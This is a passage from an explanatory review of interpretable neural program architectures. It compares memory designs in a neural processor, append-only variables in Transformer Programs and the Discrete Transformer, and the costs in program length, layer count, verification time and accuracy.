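| With NTM-style memory | 0.0000 | 100% |
| Without memory | 0.0000 | 100% |
| With memory, but no training on operation labels | 0.0412 | 74.5% |
| Transformer that predicts the registers directly | 0.0587 | No operations to check |

The memory made no difference here. In one run that Silva examined, the network spread its reads and writes evenly over all the memory cells and did the computation in the registers. The training labels for operations mattered much more. Agreement was lower without them, but some of that loss may be harmless because AND and MUL use the same formula and so always give the same result.

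Silva then hid the names of the operations and used tasks that require storing values for later use. On new tasks and lengths, the average error was 0.343 with the NTM-style memory and 0.364 without it. A different memory, which feeds stored values directly into the calculation, reduced the error to 0.301, or 0.243 with eight-bit rounding. These errors are large, since guessing 0.5 every time would give an average error of 0.25 if the correct values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The processor can execute instructions it receives but is poor at working out what they should be.

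### How close this is to immutable registers

Appended variables closely resemble the write-once registers of Feser and colleagues. In both, the architecture fixes in advance where each result is stored, nothing overwrites it, and the model learns which earlier results to read.

The resemblance is structural, and the designers give other reasons for appending results. For Transformer Programs, Friedman and colleagues followed Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, in storing results in separate places so they could trace information between modules. Zhang and colleagues adapted this idea from Transformer Programs to stop features from interfering with one another.

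Silva cites earlier work that makes a more direct comparison, describing the keys and values in transformer attention as a "write-once memory". This also fits ordinary language models, which can read the stored keys and values of earlier tokens as they generate text but cannot change them. Ordinary transformers are still hard to read, so append-only storage is not enough to make a program readable. Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer also keep each module's result separate and make hard choices about what each module reads.

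A reader can check a run of the neural processor even though it overwrites registers. Each instruction changes one register, and the execution trace keeps a copy of all the registers after every step. Immutable variables are more useful to someone who wants to understand a program without running it.

No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of appending results in these transformers. Zhang and colleagues varied the numbers of layers, heads, small networks and inputs, while Lee and colleagues varied the training data, model size and training method. A direct test would keep the hard choices but let some modules write to the same place. Without that test, most of the benefit could come from the hard choices or the restricted modules.

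### What the constraints cost

Appending gives later modules more variables to choose from. In the 96-module frequency-ranking program, modules in the last layer can read the results of 72 earlier ones. Spare modules also make programs longer. With four layers, each with four heads and four small networks, the Discrete Transformer produced programs of 78 to 96 lines for three simple tasks. A penalty on the output weights shortened them to between 22 and 42 lines with little loss of accuracy.

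Because the number of layers is fixed, some simple algorithms also require many layers or a large lookup table. To show that a Transformer Program can add correctly, Lee and colleagues wrote one by hand that passes the carry from layer to layer, which takes $n+2$ layers for $n$-digit numbers. Their hand-written program for frequency ranking uses a lookup table with roughly $N^V$ entries for sequences of length $N$ with $V$ different symbols, or about 262,000 for eight positions and six symbols. More efficient programs may exist.

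Verification time also grows quickly with input length. For one counting program, the solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven, including a start marker, and did not finish length eight within eight hours. The researchers instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of length eight and found no errors.

Ordinary transformers were more accurate than Transformer Programs on most of the algorithmic tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, because for many tasks they could write a perfect Transformer Program that gradient descent failed to find.

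The constraints did not always reduce accuracy. A Transformer Program scored 76.1 at finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. These are F1 scores, which account for both missed names and false alarms. Both models were small, and the sentences had at most 32 words. One rule in the program makes "location" more likely after a word from a learned group that includes "at", "In" and "Saturday". A reader can trace how the program uses this group but has to guess what its words have in common.
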